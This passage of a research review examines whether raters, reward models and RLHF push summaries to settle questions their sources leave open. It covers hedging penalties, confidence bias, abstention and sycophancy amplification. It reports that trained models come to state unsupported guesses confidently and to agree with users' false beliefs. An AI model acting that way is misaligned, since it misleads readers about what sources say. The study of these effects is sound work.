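| At least two of the three judged the sentence faithful | 20% | 89% |
| Workers preferred this version | 23% | 77% |

When workers preferred a rewrite, they also rated each reason the model had given for the change. By majority vote, they judged 69% of these reasons important to their choice. The researchers also included three nonsensical reasons, which the workers rejected in five of six judgments. So the workers did not accept just any reason, but they saw the reasons only after choosing and may have adopted some in hindsight.

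### What the 77% covers

The paper does not state how many sentences the workers compared, but its percentages fit a total of 91. If that is the total, the workers preferred the rewrite for 70 sentences and the original for 21. With the margin of error, the share for which they preferred the rewrite would be between about 67% and 84%, so the sample is small but large enough to rule out an even split.

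A bigger limitation is that the result pools all four types of ambiguity. The explicit type, in which a summary spells out what the story only implies or leaves open, was the rarest in the collection. If it was also the rarest in the test, it accounted for at most 22 of the 91 sentences. The workers could then have preferred the original in nearly all of those cases and still favoured rewrites 77% of the time overall. Nothing suggests that they did, but Subbiah and colleagues note that some readers like this kind of interpretive leap. Claude was also instructed to leave alone any sentence that was only commentary on the story, so the test provides little evidence about open interpretation.

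The order of the questions probably affected the choices too, because every worker had judged the sentence's faithfulness just before choosing. Hosking and colleagues' raters seemed to penalise errors more when they had just checked for them. The workers also knew which sentence to examine, whereas a rater comparing two whole summaries has to find it. The experiment therefore shows what people choose after being directed to the relevant sentence.

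Finally, the original sentences were easy to fault. The workers judged only a fifth of them faithful. They would probably have accepted more sentences like the one that says why the city is building a parking garage.

### What OpenAI's labelers rewarded

In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers choose the best of four summaries of a Reddit post or news article. They trained a version of GPT-2, a small early language model, on 60,000 of these choices. The resulting models, which the paper calls "smart copiers", mostly copied whole sentences from the source but skipped irrelevant openings, such as a greeting at the start of a post.

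A copied sentence seldom settles anything that the source leaves open. If a doctor's note mentions "possible pneumonia", so does the copy. The labelers preferred the copying model's summaries to those written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They liked a summary made of the source's first three sentences slightly better still.

The researchers also trained a version on human-written summaries before training it on the labelers' choices. It paraphrased far more, and the labelers usually preferred the version that copied.

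| Result | Copier, Reddit | Paraphraser, Reddit | Copier, news | Paraphraser, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences copied | 71% | 6% | 98% | 30% |
| Accurate summaries, of 30 that the researchers checked | 26 | 11 | 29 | 20 |
| Labelers preferred it to the other version | 80% | 20% | 74% | 26% |

The instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying. Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for why labelers rewarded copying. The first is that copying was the easiest way for the model to be accurate, so labelers who rewarded accuracy also rewarded copying. The second is that some labelers may have looked for copied wording as a quick check, without comparing the summary's meaning with the source's. This would help explain why the human-written summaries did poorly, which the researchers took as a sign that labelers were not judging quality as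 intended. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, labelers agreed with the researchers 46% of the time and the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

On either explanation, these labelers did not reward summaries for settling open questions. But the paraphrasing models of 2019 made crude mistakes, such as swapping names or joining unrelated sentences, which are much easier to reject than a plausible guess. A labeler who only looks for copied wording would also accept a copied sentence with "because" added, much as some automatic detectors do.

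In the 2020 follow-up study, Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labelers much more closely. They trained the labelers on shared examples, gave them regular feedback and answered their questions in a chat room. They also wrote separate instructions for two kinds of task, and the two sets treat accuracy differently.

In one task, labelers scored summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy and other qualities. A summary that added even a small detail not in the post could get at most 5 for accuracy. A substantial addition lowered the score to 4, and a summary with any misleading implications could not get a 7. Dana's threat would lower summary A's accuracy score by about three points.

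In the other task, labelers compared two summaries, and their choices supplied the training data for the reward model. The instructions set no fixed penalty but list six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. A labeler could follow them and still choose a summary with an unsupported statement because it was clearer and conveyed the essence better, which is roughly the argument for choosing summary A.

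However, the labelers also had an unusual safeguard, which was to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post. The researchers introduced this step to expose ambiguous wording, but it could also expose a reading that the summary had added. Someone who has just written "Dana is threatening to quit" will probably look for the threat in the messages.

Ratings of news summaries give more direct evidence of how these labelers treated additions. On the same 7-point scale, they gave an article's first three sentences an average of 6.23 for overall quality and the news site's own summary 5.54. The researchers examined the 20 cases, out of 143, where the gap was at least three points. In 10 of them, the site's summary included information that the article lacked, and in 13 it left out a key point. The added information was probably true, since it came from the news site,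 but the labelers couldn't know that and marked it down.

This is good evidence that trained raters can penalize unsupported statements, but it comes from the most lopsided cases, and at least three of the summaries had both faults. A new fact is also easier to spot than an inference that fits the article.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) cites the 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues for the opposite conclusion, that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong response over a hedged, accurate one. The paper argues that preference training rewards models for sounding as if they know things. But the 2020 study does not show that raters have this preference, because it did not compare confident summaries with hedged ones. Its closest example, the pair about wedding dresses, contrasts accuracy with coverage. DeVilling's claim may still hold for other raters, and some preference datasets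 do penalise uncertain wording.

### How much one invented fact costs

The labelers' comparisons can still show how much unsupported statements counted against a summary. In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) analysed 5,000 of the Reddit comparisons that OpenAI released. They used GPT-4 to split each summary into single facts and check each one against the post. GPT-4 also judged whether the summary was fluent, clear and on topic, and whether it matched the post's style and purpose.

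GPT-4's instructions included a worked example about a mayor who was likely to seek financial aid for a son's education despite a six-figure salary. In the example, the claim that the mayor has said the family will struggle with the cost is marked inaccurate, so the count of invented facts should include at least some plausible inferences. In a manual check, GPT-4 was right about invented facts 89% of the time.

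The researchers then treated each feature as a player in a league. When a summary won a comparison, each of its features scored a win over every feature of the losing summary, except for features that both had. A version of the Bradley–Terry formula turns these wins into a strength p for each feature, and the predicted chance that feature i beats feature j is

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Having many invented facts was the weakest feature, at 0.0067, and having two was the sixth weakest, at 0.0142. Having none was the seventh strongest, at 0.0377. By the formula, having no invented facts beats having many 85% of the time and beats having two 73% of the time.

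The feature that most closely matches summary A is a single invented fact. It was among neither the ten strongest features nor the ten weakest, so its strength lies between 0.0171 and 0.0316, the values at the ends of those two lists. On these figures, a summary with no invented facts beats a summary with one 54% to 69% of the time. The labelers seem to have disliked even one invented fact, but perhaps only slightly.

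The second-strongest feature, at 0.0591, was being "unambiguous", but this does not establish that labelers liked summaries that settle things. GPT-4 judged clarity without seeing the post, so summary A would pass easily, while a summary that lists two readings of Dana's message might not. But summary B is also clear, and the clear summaries in the dataset tended to be the accurate ones. The analysis cannot separate a preference for clarity from a preference for accuracy, because it credits all of a winning summary's features equally, whether or not they influenced the labeler.

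*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) also suggests that small errors carry little weight, though it examined choices between chatbot answers, not summaries. It estimates that when the other features it measured are equal, an average user picks an answer with a perfect accuracy score over one that scored 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time. The same user picks a 7 over a 3 in 73% of cases. About 16% of users gave accuracy no weight, although errors in the scoring may explain part of this.

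A rater can also recognise that a summary is less faithful and still prefer it for another reason. In the study by Liu and colleagues, raters scored human-written summaries higher than models' summaries for faithfulness and informativeness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. But they scored the human-written summaries 0.13 to 0.25 points lower for coherence than summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest this helps explain why studies that ask only for an overall preference often find models' summaries competitive with human-written ones.

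### When readers want an inference

Some readers want a summary to go beyond its sources, although the evidence so far has concerned how severely raters punish unsupported statements. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each wrote a short review on a clinical question, and three models wrote reviews on the same questions from abstracts in a medical database. The specialists then evaluated all four reviews on each of five questions they had not written about, without knowing who had written which.

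The raters preferred the expert's review in 26 of 50 evaluations, where chance would give 12 or 13. Yet the review averaged 9.14 out of 10 for correctness, almost the same as the 9.12 for Claude Sonnet, the best of the models. Something other than correctness must explain much of the preference.

The specialists' comments suggest that they preferred reviews that drew the literature together and helped a clinician interpret it. One faulted a review for "just listing stuff rather than making recommendations". On controversial topics, they valued expert judgment even when no reference supported it. Under a strict faithfulness rule, such a judgment would count as an unsupported inference.

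But the specialists also praised caution in their comments. One valued a clarification that it was "too premature to draw any definitive conclusion", which leaves a question open. The specialists seem to have wanted a competent judgment about what the evidence can and cannot settle, and they had the training to recognise one. They also wrote many of these comments to explain which review they thought a person had written, rather than which they preferred. One correctly identified the expert's review but thought GPT-4o's was perhaps more useful because it gave dose ranges.

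People also like a chatbot to work out what they mean. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), participants chose between ordinary replies and replies from a model instructed to consider what the user's message implied. They preferred the instructed model's reply in 196 of 290 choices (68%). The researchers had selected the pairs after seeing ratings from an earlier experiment, so the figure is not an estimate for replies in general.

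Conversation also differs from summarization because users know what they meant by a hint and can tell whether the model understood it. A rater reading Dana's message doesn't know what Dana meant, and may reward a confident guess as much as a correct one.

### Asking the user

A chatbot can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question, an option that a summary lacks. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) tested whether people prefer being asked to getting a list of every interpretation with its answer. One of its examples asks who the longest-serving manager in football's Premier League is, which depends on whether the user means years or games.

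The researchers asked three crowd workers about each of 100 such questions. A majority preferred the clarifying question for 59 of them and the full list for 33, and there was no majority for the other 8. All three workers preferred the clarifying question 23 times and the list 5 times. They agreed on the list only when the question had at most three readings.

Workers who preferred the clarifying question called it concise and easy to use, while those who preferred the list found it clearer and more specific. This suggests that a summary listing every reading of Dana's message could lose a comparison simply because it is tedious. But the workers were not offered a single answer that ignored the ambiguity, so the test does not show whether they would have preferred one to the question or the list. They were also judging questions from a dataset, not questions they needed answered themselves.

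Raters may seldom see a clarifying question among the outputs they compare. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked whether it is ambiguous, but otherwise overwhelmingly answer it directly. Giving the models relevant documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification. If both outputs answer directly, the rater can't reward a model for asking.

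Clarifying questions can also make people less careful. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 180 participants that compared assistants that asked such questions with assistants that did not. The questions made participants more satisfied and more likely to feel understood, but participants also spent less time reviewing the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including some that broke a requirement they had stated. They accepted these violations more often when the assistant had asked about that part of the decision. The questions seem to have sometimes led participants to trust the assistant more than its answers warranted.

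### Combining noticing and choosing

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the raters differed in how likely they were to notice an unsupported statement. The story readers had just judged the sentence in question, and OpenAI closely supervised its labelers in 2020. Ordinary raters miss more of these statements, and a rater who misses one can still be influenced by the clarity or confidence it adds.

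*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests how strong that influence could be. Participants read a partner's replies to instructions for placing puzzle pieces, without seeing the board. On average, they rated the likely correctness of generic replies at 78 out of 100 and of hedged replies at 56. Hedging also made them much better at catching mistakes: they accepted 78% of wrong moves after a generic reply but 36% after a hedged one, close to the 30% they accepted when they could see the board. So hedged replies got lower ratings partly because people stopped trusting moves that were wrong. The task was very different from summarization, but a summary that hedges could lose points with raters in the same way, even as it helps them.

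A simple calculation shows how noticing and choosing combine. Let n be the share of raters who notice that a summary resolves an open question. Let v be the chance that a rater who notices chooses that summary anyway, and u the chance that a rater who does not notice chooses it. The summary then wins a share of comparisons equal to

n × v + (1 − n) × u

Suppose the summary that resolves the question wins 23% of comparisons among raters who notice (v), as in the rewriting experiment, and 65% among those who don't (u). If 30% of raters notice, it wins 52% of comparisons overall (0.3 × 0.23 + 0.7 × 0.65). If 60% notice, it wins 40%. It wins half when about 36% notice.

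Only the 23% comes from a study, and it only approximates v. It covers all four types of ambiguity, and some of the workers who preferred an original sentence may have thought that sentence was faithful. The 65% is a guess. To measure it, researchers would need pairs of summaries that differ only in whether they settle an open question, and raters who hadn't been asked about faithfulness. The table shows how the result changes with other values, keeping v at 23%.

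| Raters who notice | Wins if u is 50% | Wins if u is 65% | Wins if u is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 61% | 74% |
| 30% | 42% | 52% | 63% |
| 60% | 34% | 40% | 46% |
| 90% | 26% | 27% | 29% |

Raters who notice the addition reject the summary that resolves the question, so that summary always loses overall if the raters who miss the addition have no preference. The third premise therefore holds only if many raters miss the addition and those raters like something that comes with it.

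Real noticing rates seem to fall on both sides of the break-even point. The first workers who checked story summaries caught 58% of the unfaithful ones, while Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers marked unfaithful content in confident outputs at only 13% of the researchers' rate. With u at 65%, the resolved summary would win 41% of comparisons at the first rate and 60% at the second. Both rates cover errors in general, though, and a plausible guess is probably harder to notice than most errors.

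The rate will also vary from one addition to the next. Suppose that 70% of raters notice Dana's threat but only 20% notice the added "because" in the summary about the parking garage. With the same values of u and v, the summary with the threat wins 36% of its comparisons and the one with the "because" wins 57%. Training on both sets of choices would discourage additions like the threat and encourage ones like the "because", which readers are less likely to notice.

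## What reward models learn about uncertainty and clarification

The fourth premise is that reward models learn raters' preference for additions such as the "because". A direct test would have a reward model score two summaries that differ only in whether they settle a question the source leaves open. The closest studies instead tested how reward models score hedges, stated confidence, vague text and refusals to answer, so their evidence on the premise is indirect.

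### Hedges in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched preference data for expressions of certainty and doubt. They call a phrase such as "I'm certain" a strengthener and one such as "I'm not sure" a weakener; a plain statement contains neither.

They collected these phrases by putting 284 exam questions to nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models, using 49 prompts, most of which asked for a statement of certainty. They read the answers, wrote search patterns for the phrases they found and checked samples by hand. After six rounds, the patterns were over 90% accurate and covered 76 strengtheners and 105 weakeners.

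The researchers then compared how often such phrases appeared in the chosen and rejected texts of four datasets, including OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot replies.

| Phrase | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Raters mildly disliked doubtful phrases (weakeners) and did not favor confident ones (strengtheners). Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so the average win rate is 50%. Texts with a weakener won about 47% of the time, and texts with a strengthener about 48%. When the two texts differed in type, raters chose weakened texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. They also slightly preferred plain texts to strengthened ones.

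Raters' dislike of hedged texts may not be about wording. When models answered the exam questions, 53% of answers with a strengthener were right, compared with 32% of those with a weakener. If the same holds in the preference data, raters may have rejected some hedged texts because they were worse. The results also pool all four datasets, so there is no separate figure for summaries. The most common weakeners on the list are phrases like "I cannot say for certain", which a summary would seldom contain.

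### From a mild dislike to a large penalty

OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, had trained a reward model on these four datasets. Zhou and colleagues used it to score replies to questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" Each reply was only an opening, such as "I think it's", so the scores reflect only the wording. Plain openings averaged 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86.

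By the Bradley–Terry formula, gaps of that size mean that a weakened opening loses to a plain one 99.7% of the time and to a strengthened one 94% of the time. The raters' choices had been close to even. The comparison is rough, though, because the texts that raters compared differed in many ways, while these openings differ in one phrase, and because the reward model was scoring fragments unlike most of its training data.

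The reward model's scores only partly match how people react to the same phrases. In a separate experiment, 25 participants saw the openings and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on the answer 86% of the time with plain openings, 89% with strengthened ones and 10% with weakened ones. The reward model also gave weakened openings low scores, but it scored strengthened openings far below plain ones, although participants relied on both about equally.

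The researchers also compared models at different stages of training. Among OpenAI's GPT-3 models, the base model and the one with supervised fine-tuning used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the one trained with RLHF did the opposite. LLaMA-2 showed the same reversal, but that comparison was between base models and models trained with both fine-tuning and RLHF.

The prompts may explain why the model used strengtheners even though neither the raters nor the reward model favoured them over plain statements. Forty of the 49 prompts asked for an expression of certainty or doubt, and a model that has learned to avoid weakeners has mostly strengtheners left to use.

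### Why disliking doubt differs from liking an invented reading

Neither summary A nor summary B contains a weakener or a strengthener, so a reward model that only penalises doubtful wording has no basis for scoring one above the other.

The penalty would affect other summaries of the same messages. "Dana may want help or may be thinking of quitting" is faithful but could lose points for each "may". "Dana may be thinking of quitting" could score below summary A, which makes a similar guess without a hedge. Training with a reward model that applied this penalty would therefore make a language model less likely to list possible readings or to mark its guesses as guesses. It would not make the model less likely to write summaries like B, which keeps the question open in plain words.

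Lost hedges are a more direct concern. A summary that drops "possible" from "possible pneumonia" states the diagnosis as fact. But "possible" reports the doctor's doubt, while "I'm not sure" expresses the model's own. The test with capitals cannot show whether a reward model treats the two alike or has learned that when a model admits ignorance, its answer is usually poor.

### Identical answers with different confidence

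In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) removed one weakness of the preference-data comparison by keeping the answer the same. They took pairs of replies from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added a line stating a confidence score from 0 to 10. High scores were chosen at random from 7 to 10, and low scores from 0 to 3. They then scored the replies with a reward model and with a model trained with DPO, which can score replies in the same way.

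Both models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether RewardBench counts the reply as better or worse. Because the two copies contained the same reply, differences in quality can't explain this preference. When the researchers gave the worse reply a high score and the better reply a low one, the models picked the worse reply much more often than before. However, this bias is toward a numerical score, which summaries rarely include.

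*One Bias After Another* is closer to ordinary language. In it, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on four sets of questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They worded each answer in two ways, "The answer is …" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". In their view, a reward model that can do the task should rank the four kinds of answer like this:

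correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

The reward models did not follow this order. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct. On grade-school mathematics, the best-ranked of the five models preferred the hedged correct answer to a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, the models favoured the direct one in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

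One of the five was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. It lost 9.4 points, while the four newer models lost between 22.6 and 30.6. This may be partly because it had less accuracy to lose, as it did no better than chance on some of the mathematics. But it also preferred direct wording less consistently. When it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, it favoured the direct version of the correct answer in 64% to 79% of cases, compared with 85% to 100% for the newer models. Newer reward models therefore penalise doubt too.

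These results are strong evidence that reward models penalise a speaker's doubt even when the answer is right. They show little about how reward models treat a source's own hedges, because the questions came without a source text and the researchers used only one hedging phrase.

### Correcting the penalty

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model with extra pairs made from the same reply. If raters chose the reply, the copy with high confidence should win, and if they rejected it, the copy with low confidence should win. The other correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during reinforcement learning:

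adjusted score = r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reply's score with the confidence statement removed, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If m is 1.0, a reply that scores 1.5 rises to 1.9 when it states 90% confidence and falls to 1.2 when it states 20%. A reply that scores 0.5 falls to 0.1 at 90% confidence and rises to 0.8 at 20%. The model therefore scores higher if it states high confidence only in replies whose r is above m.

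The researchers tested both corrections on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. On one set of common-sense questions, the gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy was 17 points after ordinary reinforcement learning. The retrained reward model reduced the gap to 12 points and the adjusted score reduced it to 5, while accuracy hardly changed.

Both methods assume that the better-rated reply deserves more confidence. This assumption works for exam questions if raters or the reward model can usually recognise the right answer. If raters prefer summary A because they didn't notice that its threat was invented, the first method would teach the reward model that the threat should be stated with high confidence.

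Fein and colleagues instead remove the penalty from inside the reward model. Before it gives a score, a reward model turns the text into a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average these lists over hedged answers and over direct ones, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that tracks hedging. The corrected list is

h′ = h − (p · h) p

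where p · h measures how far h points along the hedging direction. The reward model calculates its score from h′, which no longer has any component in that direction.

The correction needs no retraining. It brought the average accuracy loss from hedging close to zero for all five models, between −3.6 and 1.8 points, without lowering average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test. The corrected models generally still favoured direct wording for questions they had ranked correctly, but favoured hedged wording more often for those they had ranked incorrectly.

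This might stop a reward model from marking down "Dana may be thinking of quitting" for the word "may". It probably wouldn't change the choice between summaries A and B, which are equally direct. A preference for invented readings could also be harder to isolate, because an unsupported guess may be hard to separate from a sound inference. The same method failed for a similar reason on reward models' tendency to favor agreement with a user's wrong answer. It could not reduce harmful agreement without reducing useful agreement or causing other trade-offs.

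### Preferences that raters do not share

Reward models can pass on what raters like, but they can also pick up preferences that raters don't have. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features of model-written text: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite replies to 100 questions to produce pairs that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models.

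On average, having more of a feature correlated positively with being the reward models' choice (+0.36) but slightly negatively with being the humans' choice (−0.12).

The reward models' training data offers a partial explanation. Raters had chosen the reply with jargon 54% of the time when only one of the two used it, and the list 65.5% of the time when only one was a list. These features may have come with other qualities that the raters wanted, and a reward model could learn to favor the features instead of those qualities. In the controlled pairs, the reward models chose the reply with more jargon 47.5% of the time, while humans chose it only 21% of the time.

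Settled readings could become a shortcut in the same way. If summaries that add a "because" also tend to be more fluent, a reward model could learn to give higher scores to the "because" even though raters were choosing fluency. The fourth premise might then be false as stated, since raters had no preference for settled readings that the model could learn, but the model would still reward those readings.

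Reward models chose the vaguer reply in about 61% of pairs, much more often than the human judges did. This seems at first to count against the previous point, because models that score vague text highly might also give higher scores to summaries that leave questions open.

In this study, "vague" means broad rather than hedged. The rewriting prompt called for an overview that touches on many aspects without much detail about any of them. One example says that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being", and each of those claims is stated without hedging. The researchers served as the human judges for these pairs because the questions were about language technology research and needed specialist knowledge.

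A preference for this kind of text could lead a reward model to favour summaries that say too little or summaries that claim too much. It might favour "Dana and Sam discuss workload and next steps", which leaves out the threat. It might equally favour a broad medical conclusion over a result about particular patients.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the reward models' bias towards vague replies by adding training pairs in which the chosen reply is preferred to a vaguer rewrite of the rejected one. The models then disagreed with the human majority on vagueness almost 23 percentage points less often, and their RewardBench scores hardly changed. The same treatment slightly increased disagreement about flattery and lists, which the models had not favoured more than people did.

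### When raters disagree

Raters who notice an invented threat and raters who miss it will often vote differently. What a reward model learns then depends on how the developer combines their votes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people compared each pair of chatbot replies. Not counting slight preferences, raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

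The usual practice is to keep the majority's choice and treat dissenting choices as noise. When the researchers examined a sample of the disagreements, most reflected differences in taste or in how people read the request. In about a fifth, the request was underspecified and the two replies reflected different, valid readings of it. Errors in the replies contributed to 14% of disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

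If three of five raters choose summary A, the majority label records a win for A and omits the two votes against it. Training on every vote separately should help in principle, since the reward model could learn that A wins 60% of the time. In the experiments, however, ordinary reward models were no better than chance at telling pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on, even when trained on all the votes.

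Zhang and colleagues therefore trained distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each reply. One version predicts a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which is larger when raters are likely to disagree about the reply. The difference between the scores of two replies also has a distribution, centred on μ_A − μ_B. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training adjusts the predictions so that the share of the distribution in each category matches the raters' votes.

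In an invented example, summary A has a mean score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 2, because some raters like the threat's clarity and others object to it. Summary B has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores vary independently, the model predicts that 26% of raters will strongly prefer A and 20% will strongly prefer B. An ordinary reward model with the same two means would give A a 55% chance of winning, and it would predict the same if no rater had a strong preference.

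The distributional models picked the preferred reply about as accurately as ordinary reward models and were better at spotting pairs that raters disagreed on. The best versions scored 0.62 on one dataset and 0.65 on the other at this second task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while every ordinary model scored below 0.5. The signal is still weak, and because it detects only disagreement, it would miss an invented reading that nearly all raters overlooked.

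### How model judges treat clarifying questions

Developers also use language models as judges, to compare systems and to produce training data. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge picked a winner about as often when raters had disagreed (74% of pairs) as when they had agreed (73%).

The researchers then looked at replies to underspecified requests. A judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to replies that answered several interpretations, but 6.94 to replies that asked the user what they meant. In a second benchmark, they examined the 50 requests that their distributional model rated most divisive. In six of these, one system had asked for clarification while others answered directly, and the judge ruled against the clarifying reply in five of the six. They conclude that such evaluations "unduly punish" systems that ask.

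The first result is partly good news for faithful summaries, since the judge rewarded replies that set out several readings. Crowd workers in the earlier test of ambiguous questions had instead tended to prefer a clarifying question to a full list. But the scores of 8.48 and 6.94 don't include replies that silently chose one reading. The six cases do compare a clarifying question with a direct answer, but six is too few to establish much, and a direct answer to an ambiguous request isn't necessarily unfaithful.

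### When the source does not contain the answer

The closest test of the fourth premise uses sources that don't address the question. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from criminal law. Someone asks what sentence the accused received, and the retrieved passages don't mention it. One reply states that the context is insufficient, while the other gives the sentence as five years.

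The researchers ran reward models on ContextualJudgeBench, an existing set of such pairs from general subjects. Where the source lacked the answer, Skywork-Reward-8B preferred the abstaining reply in only 2% of pairs, apparently one out of 50. Two other specialised models preferred it in 32% and 50% of pairs. Even with so few pairs, 2% is far below the 50% expected from guessing.

A Skywork model of the same size did better on related tasks in *RAG-RewardBench* (2024), which tested 45 reward models on replies based on retrieved documents. It averaged about 70%. A general bias against refusals does not fully explain the 2% score. When the source contained the answer, the model that received that score preferred the reply that gave the answer in 70% of pairs, so it sometimes preferred an unnecessary refusal.

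This is the best evidence that a reward model can favour an answer the source doesn't give. But the two replies differ in much more than whether they settle the question, because one of them declines the user's task. Summary B doesn't decline the task, so a reward model that penalises abstention could still score it well.

The benchmark also includes pairs of summaries in which one is less faithful. The three specialised models chose the more faithful summary in 52% to 60% of these pairs, which is not clearly better than guessing on such a small set. That suggests reward models often fail to detect unfaithfulness in summaries, but it doesn't show that they prefer it. The average could also be near 50% if the models prefer summaries with plausible guesses but reject those with cruder errors.

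Franzone and colleagues then used DPO to train an ordinary language model, Ministral-8B, to judge replies against their sources. Its preference for abstaining when the source lacked the answer rose from 30% to 78%. It scored 56.8% on the pairs of summaries both before and after training, so learning when to prefer abstention did not measurably improve its ability to recognise a faithful summary.

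## Whether preference training makes the habit more common

A reward model's preference for the "because" in the parking garage summary has no effect until a developer trains a language model on its scores. The fifth premise is that this training, or direct training on raters' comparisons, makes language models settle open questions more often. In theory, even a small preference can produce a large change. The few measurements of real models cover faithfulness in general or the persuasiveness of wrong answers, not how often models settle questions the source leaves open.

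### How training enlarges a small preference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises a model's average score minus β times its drift from the starting model. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the exact solution to this problem: multiply the starting probability of each output by e^(score/β), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If summaries that settle a question all score g points more than summaries that leave it open, it follows that

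odds after training = odds before training × e^(g/β)

Here the odds are the share of summaries that settle the question divided by the share that don't.

By the Bradley–Terry formula, if raters choose the settled version 55% of the time, the gap g is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If a model settles the question in 20% of its summaries before training, the odds are 0.25. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by 7.4, and the share rises to 65%. With β at 0.5, it multiplies them by only 1.5, and the share rises to 27%.

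The table shows the share of summaries that settle the question after training, always starting from 20%.

| Comparisons won by the settled version | Score gap | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.28 | 99% | 81% | 31% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 93% | 65% | 27% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 45% | −0.20 | under 1% | 3% | 14% |
| 36% | −0.58 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 7% |

The top and bottom rows use the win rates invented earlier for the added "because" (57%) and for Dana's threat (36%). With β at 0.1, training on the same raters' choices would make additions like the "because" four times as common and almost eliminate additions like the threat. Those raters would probably think the trained model had become more careful, since the additions left in its summaries would be the ones they tend to miss. If raters rejected settled versions as often as Subbiah and colleagues'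 readers rejected the original sentences, the habit would fall from 20% to 2% even with β at 0.5.

These figures are not forecasts, because they assume that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly and that the 55% reflects only whether a summary settles the question, with clarity, length and everything else equal. They also assume that training reaches the exact solution. In practice, developers stop after a limited number of steps, and the algorithm adjusts parameters that all outputs share, so it can't set each output's probability separately.

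The formula also gives every settled summary the same score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) covers the case where scores vary. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but its result applies to any feature that an output either has or lacks. Training makes the feature more common if the starting model's outputs with the feature have a higher average e^(score/β) than its outputs without it. When β is very large, comparing the average scores is enough, but when β is small, the result depends mostly on the highest scores.

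This matters for open questions because some additions are much easier to spot than others. Suppose nine in ten of the summaries that settle a question do it subtly and win 60% of comparisons with summaries that leave it open. The other one in ten do it crudely and win 1%. The crude summaries lose so heavily that summaries that settle the question score slightly lower on average, by 0.09 points. Training still makes settling more common, because it adds more subtle summaries than it removes crude ones, even though the crude ones almost disappear. The share of summaries that settle the question rises from 20% to 34% with β at 0.5 and to 93% with β at 0.1.

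The effect also depends on how often the starting model has the habit. If it settles an open question in only 1% of summaries, training on a 55% preference for such summaries with β at 0.1 raises the share to 7%, not 65%.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether a reward model's scores predict which way a model will change. For factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or challenges a right one, they had a model write 64 replies agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

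The researchers then drew several replies from a model that had not had preference training and kept the one with the highest score, which favours high-scoring outputs much as reinforcement learning does. As the number of draws grew, the kept reply agreed with the user more often on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. The same reward model can make a habit more common on some inputs and rarer on others. The test did not involve summaries, but if reward models score them similarly, a developer who tracks only the average could miss a rise in guessing on the sources where it is most likely.

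### Reddit summaries before and after training

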